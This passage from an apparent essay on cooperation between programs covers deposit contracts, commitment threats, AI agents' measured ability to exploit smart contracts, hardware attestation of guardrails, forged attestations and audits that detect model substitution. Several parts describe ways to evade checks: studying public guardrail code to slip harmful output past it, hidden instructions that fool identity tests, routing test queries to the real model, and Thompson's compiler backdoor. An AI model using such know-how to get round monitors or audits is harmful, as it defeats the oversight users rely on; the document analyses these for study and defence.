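| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
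| **Defect** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) shows that the deposit must exceed both T − R, the gain from betraying a cooperator, and P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector. Here these are 2 and 1, so any deposit above 2 is enough. If both players cooperate, neither loses anything, though both need to have the money and lock it up for a while.

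The contract should take effect only if both players sign. Otherwise, a player who signed alone would be committed to cooperating, and the other could defect and get 5. With this condition, signing is the dominant choice. A player who signs gets 3 if the other signs too, and if the other doesn't, both defect and get 1 as before.

A stricter contract, which returned deposits only if both players cooperated, would work less well. A player facing a defector would then get −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so mutual defection would still be an equilibrium, with lower payoffs than in the original game. Players might have to accept such a rule if the contract can detect that the exchange failed but not who was to blame.

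As in a program game, a defector suffers the loss in the same encounter, so the discount factor doesn't matter. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as an asset that people can put up as collateral in brief encounters. Someone with no reputation can put up a deposit instead.

Deposits can also prevent cooperation that harms a third party. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), a client wants two cloud providers to run the same computation honestly instead of colluding. If the deposits are large enough, the only equilibrium is for both providers to work honestly.

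But signing is voluntary. A strong player who gets 4 by attacking a weak neighbour has no reason to sign a contract under which it would keep the peace and get 3.

### Watching actions instead of reading programs

A deposit contract changes the payoffs, whereas CliqueBot and FairBot make one player's move depend on the other's code. Because the contract doesn't require reading the other player's code, it can work with a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as someone can observe what the network does and its owner has money to lose.

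In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) compare the two approaches using cars at an intersection. A signal tells one car to stop and the other to proceed with caution. The second car gets 6 points by obeying and 7 by driving fast, so it would obey if it had committed to destroy more than 1 of its points after disobeying. The cars could instead inspect each other's programs and agree to obey the signal. But a car would get more points if it misread "caution" as "fast", and its owner might build it to do so. If the fault were in a sensor, the other car could read the entire program without finding it.

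Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose contracts that each commit a player to a response to the other's *action*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are only four such contracts: always cooperate, always defect, match the other's move, or do the opposite. Another contract collects the commitments and deposits, finds moves that satisfy all the commitments, and carries them out.

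If two players each commit to matching the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. Gauthier's transparent players face the same ambiguity. Gudmundsson and Hougaard resolve it by assuming that players judge a set of commitments by the outcome they like best among those that fit it, here mutual cooperation. In practice, the contract that collects the commitments would need a rule for choosing that outcome.

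Commitments of this kind can also deter free-riding in larger groups. Suppose five players can each invest up to 10 in a public good, and four of them commit to investing the average of what the others invest, rounded down. If the fifth commits to investing nothing and the other four start at 10, each of the four faces an average of 7.5 and drops to 7. That lowers the average again, and their investments fall to 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, which leaves the fifth player no investments to free-ride on.

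### The advantage of committing first

A player can also use a contract to make a threat. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat the choice of a contract as a move in the game. They model the game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later options. Being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can deploy an empty one that removes nothing.

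*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which player 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then start a nuclear war that destroys both. Normally player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would have no reason to carry out a threat to start the war. But if player 1 first deploys a contract that starts the war automatically unless player 2 hands over the coin, player 2 does best to hand it over.

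In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a first mover can use the same method to take most of the gains from cooperation. Suppose player 1 deploys a contract that cooperates if player 2 deploys one particular text and defects otherwise. That text cooperates and transfers 1.9 points to player 1. Player 2 gets 1.1 by complying and at most 1 by refusing, so player 2 complies. Player 1 then gets 4.9, compared with 3 from publishing CliqueBot first. Like CliqueBot, the contract only has to check for an exact text.

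Sun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a learning agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. The other player could prevent this by deploying a contract that refuses such demands first, so both players have a reason to commit early, as in the game of chicken.

Even a contract that makes honest trade an equilibrium can be vulnerable to such threats. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse one for selling a digital item. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and both sides add a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with a digital fingerprint that the seller published earlier, and the party at fault loses its deposit.

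Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and each deposit is 1. In an honest sale, the buyer gains 4. But the seller can first commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery even if the item is right. The buyer complies because it then gets the item but loses its deposit, for a gain of 3. If it refused, it would get its money back but no item, for a gain of 0.

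The seller gets 6 either way, so its only reason to make this threat would be to harm the buyer. In this simplified version, the threat works only if the deposit is smaller than the buyer's gain of 4. The original design gives the seller more options, and there the threat works with a deposit of any size.

Landis and Schwartzbach suggest testing a contract for this weakness by checking whether its equilibrium payoffs change when players can commit beforehand, in any order. The test is quick for two players who see all earlier moves, but it can be infeasible in larger games. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that if players can't see all of each other's moves, finding the best contract is NP-complete even with only three players and one contract, and so probably impractical in large cases.

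The players don't fully control who goes first. The person who decides the order in which a blockchain processes instructions can often see them beforehand. Sun and colleagues explain that this person can simulate the effects of other people's instructions and insert their own just before or after. If a large purchase is about to raise a price, for example, they can buy first and sell afterwards. They can simulate the other players as often as they like without being simulated in return.

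### What public code costs

Anyone who can read a contract can also look for flaws in it, and a flaw may give direct access to the contract's money. In November 2025, an attacker used a flaw in Balancer, a blockchain application for trading cryptocurrencies, to steal over $120 million from its users. The blockchain ran the code correctly, but the code didn't do what its developers intended.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how well AI agents can find such flaws, in a study Anthropic published in December 2025. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agents worked only on a simulated copy of the blockchain, where each had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that used it to take money.

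Some of these attacks might have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers also reported results for attacks after the training data ended. They then had two models examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer attacks in May 2026.

| Contracts | Number | Successful attacks | Simulated takings |
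|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploited 2020–2025** | 405 | 207, by ten models together | $550.1 million |
| **Exploited after the training data ended** | 34 | 19, by three models together | up to $4.6 million |
| **No known flaws** | 2,849 | 2, by each of two models | $3,694 |
| **Exploits reported in 2026** | 12 | 12, by Claude Mythos Preview | $35 million |

Three of the four rows cover only contracts that someone had already exploited, so their success rates don't show how many contracts are vulnerable. Among the contracts with no known flaws, the agents succeeded against fewer than one in a thousand. Running GPT-5 on all of these contracts cost $3,476, which left an average profit of $109 for each flaw it found. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

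The dollar totals depend heavily on a few contracts, with two accounting for 92% of the $4.6 million. Cheng and colleagues estimate that takings have doubled every 0.7 months across Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, but they base this on only 12 contracts. The evidence that newer models are better at exploiting contracts is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. Mythos Preview was the only model they tested that exploited all 12.

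Xiao and colleagues found that the amount agents took from a contract depended mainly on how much money it held, not on how complex its code was. A contract that holds two small deposits for an hour is therefore a poor target, but a popular one that holds thousands of deposits could be worth a long search for flaws. The same agents can help authors check their code before publishing it, but an attacker needs only one serious flaw that the authors missed.

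### What a contract cannot control

A contract is a weaker commitment if someone can repair it later. Some contracts are upgradeable, for example because a fixed contract passes every request to a second one that an administrator can replace. A player who reads an upgradeable contract also needs to know who can change what it does, and whether they could do so before the exchange is over.

Readers may also have only the compiled code. Xiao and colleagues started with 39,000 recently deployed tokens that people were trading, and a public website had verified the source code of only 23,500 of them.

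A contract also can't observe the outside world, so it relies on an *oracle*, a service that supplies outside data. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is true.

Mistaken reports make deposits less effective. Suppose an oracle reports each player's move wrongly with probability e, and each deposit is d. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 − ed on average and defecting yields 5 − (1−e)d, so cooperation is better only if

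d > 2/(1−2e).

With an error rate of 10%, the deposit must exceed 2.5 instead of 2. Honest players also lose deposits by mistake. Once the error rate reaches a third, a deposit large enough to deter defection makes them lose at least 2 points on average, which is everything they gain by cooperating.

Schwartzbach's *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) describes a contract that reduces this cost by consulting the oracle only when the two sides disagree. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller sends the goods by ordinary means. If the buyer accepts them, the seller gets the money. If the buyer disputes the delivery, it must add a deposit, and the seller can then give up or contest the dispute by adding its own deposit. The oracle decides only if the seller contests, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

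Either side loses at least 80 by departing from honest behaviour if the price is 100, the deposits are 100 and the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. Landis and Schwartzbach also show that committing first gives neither side an advantage here, partly because a seller who forced a false dispute might lose it if the oracle made a mistake.

Even with a perfect oracle, a smart contract can't make anyone deliver goods, lower a tariff or keep a secret. It can only take the money a party has deposited, so it fails whenever that party would gain more from betrayal than they can afford to deposit. It also can't verify which program a company is running on its own servers without something such as remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware.

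## Hardware that vouches for the running code

Remote attestation lets one party check which program is running on someone else's computer. Hardware in the computer identifies the program as it loads and signs a statement about it that anyone can check remotely. A company could use this to prove to a rival that its server is running the program the rival has read.

### From source code to signature

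Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which runs a program in an isolated area called an enclave. Even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to see or change what happens inside. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The owner publishes a program and loads it into an enclave.
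2. The TEE computes a *hash* of the program as it loads. This is a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone had changed any part of the program.
3. The program runs on an input, produces an output, and hashes the two together.
4. The TEE puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a protected key. The chip maker or cloud provider vouches for that key.
5. The other party checks the signature. It then builds the program from the published source code, hashes the result and compares this with the hash in the document. It does the same for the input and output.

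If everything matches, the published program produced that output from that input, provided that the hardware is sound.

The owner could still present a document issued before it changed the program. To prevent this, the other party can send a new random number for the TEE to include in its document. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this on a software imitation of a security chip. The checker accepted a fresh document and rejected an old one. It also detected a change in the value representing the AI model and rejected a forged result attached to a genuine document. The experiment shows that the protocol works, but not that real hardware resists tampering.

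CliqueBot is easy to adapt to this system. Each player loads it into an enclave, and it cooperates if the opponent's attested hash equals its own. A program can't easily contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the program, but the TEE can supply it. DupocBot would also need the opponent's source code, since it can't prove anything about a program from its hash.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

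Jin and colleagues built their system for AI agents that developers run as online services. A developer may claim to protect users with a *guardrail*, software that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for harmful or false content. Users can't see whether the guardrail is running, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

The developer can put the guardrail in a public program that controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes this program, and the developer then loads the private agent as a secret input. Users can verify the guardrail without seeing the agent.

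Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. The table compares the costs with those of an ordinary server.

| | With attestation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking content for safety** | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
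| **Writing those responses** | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| **Checking facts** | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds |
| **Writing those responses** | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds |
| **Producing the signed document** | 0.10 seconds | – |
| **Renting the server** | $0.192 an hour | $0.0104 an hour |

The enclave made each of the four tasks 25% to 38% slower, an average of 30%, though Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%. The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because an enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. That could matter for a free chatbot, but 19 cents an hour is negligible for two companies making a single large deal.

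Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. The guardrail in their tests caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study its public code for ways to get harmful responses past it, just as rivals can study a published program for flaws. A financial news agent could therefore give false advice along with a valid proof that its guardrail ran.

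### What a valid attestation leaves open

As Allen and colleagues explain, an attestation certificate shows that a program produced a certain output from a certain input. A government could run an attested program that outputs "keep the tariff low" and then raise the tariff anyway. Attestation establishes what a player will do only if the enclave controls the action, for example by holding the only key that can authorise a payment.

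*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses a deal that relies on such hardware. An inventor wants an investor to pay for an idea, but the investor needs to see the idea first and could then use it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing. In the proposal, each side sends an AI agent into a secure hardware enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate. The enclave releases the idea and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

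Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. With no enclave, the inventor gets 40 and the investor gets nothing. With a perfectly secure enclave, they split the extra 60 equally even if they don't expect to meet again, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the TEE hashes the public program but not the developer's agent. If the agent could run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting it to text that the TEE can't execute. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the TEE, and users had to decide separately whether to trust it. In the version for chat services, the signed document also left out the user's question, so it didn't show what the agent was answering.

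Hidden inputs can make attestation useless in a program game. If a secret setting determines whether a program cooperates or defects, the program's hash is the same either way. Its owner can then make it defect without the other players being able to detect the change, which rules out cooperation.

The TEE hashes a program when it loads, but the program may later receive new instructions or data. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an AI agent's instructions, tools and passwords can all change while its model stays the same. Sokolov notes that the hash covers the model only if the system includes it, which not all systems do.

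**The compiler.** People read source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can add something that appears in no source code:

1. He changed a compiler so that, when it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that he knew.
2. He also made it recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone compiled a new version of the compiler.
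3. He compiled this altered compiler, installed it and removed the changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs was then clean, but every new compiler still added the password. The second change used the same quotation trick that lets a program reproduce its own text.

Attestation doesn't prevent an altered compiler from inserting a flaw that neither player can find by reading the source. If both players use that compiler, their hashes still match and the signed document is still accurate. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed using a second, independent compiler as a check. Thompson warned that similar tampering in the hardware's low-level code would be almost impossible to detect.

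### When the rival owns the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that hardware attestations could be forged. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer whose company uses TEEs, anyone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract its signing keys in under an hour. They could then forge attestations that passed the standard checks. SecurityWeek reported that the findings affected the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD, as well as attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

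Intel maintained in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products were not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type, and AMD took the same position. Schneier replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. He is right about the program game, where the opponent has physical access to the machine and the most to gain from forging a statement. According to the forum post, software updates can't repair the affected chips.

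The players could instead rent machines in someone else's guarded data centre, but they would also need proof that the program is running there. When the post appeared, attestations from Google's standard confidential machines did not identify Google, so someone with a suitable chip could produce the same attestation at home. Amazon's attestations do identify Amazon, but its enclaves don't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on trusting Amazon.

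### How often a swap has to be caught

Attestation can deter cheating even if it sometimes fails. Suppose player 1 displays a program that cooperates conditionally but can secretly run one that defects. Player 2's program detects the swap with probability q, and defects if it does. An honest player 1 gets R. A cheat gets P if caught and T otherwise, so honesty is at least as good if

R ≥ qP + (1−q)T, which simplifies to q ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

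With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 when a plan to defect may leak, and for the discount factor δ under permanent punishment. In repeated play, δ can be the probability of another round in which to punish a defector. Here there is only one round, and q is the probability that the defector is punished in it.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, derived a similar condition for people who think others may notice their plans to defect. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other player's by more. Cooperation is rational if the other player's gain, multiplied by the chance of being noticed and by the chance that the other player would otherwise cooperate, exceeds the cooperator's loss. If the other player is certain to cooperate unless they notice a plan to defect, the threshold is the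 same as in the formula for q.

### Auditing a model from its answers

When a provider offers no attestation, outsiders can try to identify its program from its output. Companies that sell access to language models have a reason to cheat, because they can charge for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that many tests of whether a provider is running the model it advertises are easy to defeat. Software trained to distinguish a model's text from a compressed version's did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

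*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive audit. The auditor sends 200 requests and runs its own copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer is. It adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, such as the amount of randomness, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The researchers tried 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute and type of request. The table shows the number of combinations in which the audit caught the provider at least half the time, as the threshold for q requires.

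| Requests answered by the substitute | Combinations with q of at least 1/2 |
|---|---|
| **5%** | 9 of 16 |
| **10%** | 13 of 16 |
| **25%** | 15 of 16 |

In one combination, the audit caught only 7% of providers that answered a quarter of the requests with an earlier version of the claimed model.

The audit also wrongly accused honest providers up to 6.9% of the time. If an honest player gets 0 whenever this happens, the threshold for q rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. All 13 combinations in the middle row still pass, with detection rates of at least 69%.

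These audits are much less useful in a single encounter, because they detect habitual swapping by sampling many answers. A rival could use the claimed model for all 200 test requests and switch to another program only for the real move. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which many companies keep secret. Even when the weights are available and the rival is running the claimed model, reading them cannot always rule out behaviour that someone planted during training.

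### How sure the reader has to be

The player who reads the code faces a different decision. Suppose it sees a conditional cooperator and, after checking, believes with probability b that this is the program running. A genuine one will cooperate if the reader does and defect if the reader defects. A fake will defect in any case. The reader therefore gets P by defecting, and cooperation is at least as good if

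bR + (1−b)S ≥ P, which simplifies to b ≥ (P−S)/(R−S).

With the usual payoffs, a reader who cooperates gains 2 points if the code is genuine and loses 1 if it is fake. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the code is genuine is above 1/3, which can be true even when the code is probably fake.

The threshold is much higher if the betrayed player is eliminated. If that outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, b must be at least 101/103, or about 0.98, so a 2% chance of a fake is enough to make cooperation a mistake.

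A player who doubts the other player also has less reason to be honest, because honesty benefits them only if the other side cooperates. The table shows how reliable detection must be at different levels of confidence in the other program.

| Belief that the other program is genuine (b) | Lowest q if betrayal is worth 0 | Lowest q if betrayal is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **0.99** | 0.50 | 0.76 |
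| **0.9** | 0.53 | No value is enough |
| **0.5** | 0.75 | No value is enough |
| **1/3** | 1 | No value is enough |

When elimination is possible, a player who is 90% sure of the other program should defect even if its own cheating would certainly be caught.

Language models don't yet weigh this kind of evidence consistently. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor's agent and scored from 0 to 1 how much each revealed about an invention. The models averaged 0.30 when told there was no TEE and 0.45 when told there was one. The average rose only to 0.47 when a tool also reported a successful attestation, and fell to 0.09 when the tool reported a failed one.

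All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation, but three also revealed less after a successful one. On average, an unverified sentence in the instructions increased disclosure more than a successful attestation did. The attestations were simulated, and disclosure measures a model's beliefs only indirectly. Still, the results suggest that some agents would refuse to cooperate even with good evidence and that others would accept an unverified claim.

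### Does repetition return one level up?

Someone has to vouch for the signing key and guard the machine. Sokolov writes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". If people trust chip makers, cloud providers and auditors because these companies would lose future business by cheating, cooperation still depends on the shadow of the future, but for the companies rather than the players.

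Good evidence supports this objection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that it makes no business sense for a provider to steal from its customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The post also reports that every blockchain project that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had controls on who could operate its machines or added them afterwards, so none was willing to rely on attestation alone.

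Stephenson and colleagues model how much protection such a penalty provides. Suppose a provider could steal a secret worth ω, with a probability p of being discovered and paying a penalty C. Theft is unprofitable if (1−p)ω ≤ pC. If p is 10% and C is $900 million, the provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $100 million. The players can raise this limit by dividing the secret among several providers, so that stealing it requires a conspiracy whose members share the gain and each risk discovery. Much of C is likely to be lost future business, so the protection still depends on repeated play, consistent with the objection.

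But the players don't need to interact again. A cloud provider with millions of customers can vouch for the code in a single encounter between strangers, much as a notary can witness a sale between people who will never meet again. The discount factor that matters is the provider's, which can be high even when the players' is 0.

This arrangement can fail in the same circumstances as ordinary repeated play. A provider close to bankruptcy has little future business to lose, and a large enough prize can outweigh any reputation. Reputation also can't deter a betrayal that nobody discovers. The forum post suggests that a government could secretly order a provider to help it. In 2023, the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The post argues that similar orders could defeat a TEE, but gives no example.

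Players can reduce their dependence on any one provider by running the same program on several machines with different owners. One honest owner is then enough to reveal a wrong result, provided that honest machines always produce the same result. Language models' words are often sampled at random, so their answers may differ even when nobody has cheated. This approach also doesn't protect secrets, because each additional owner could leak them.

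A cryptographic proof that a program produced a given output would remove the need to trust the chip maker or the machine's owner. Such proofs already exist, so relying on a company's reputation is avoidable in principle. But Cai and colleagues note that they still require a great deal of extra computation for large language models. The proofs also don't show what a program's owner does with its output, or whether the compiler added anything to the program.
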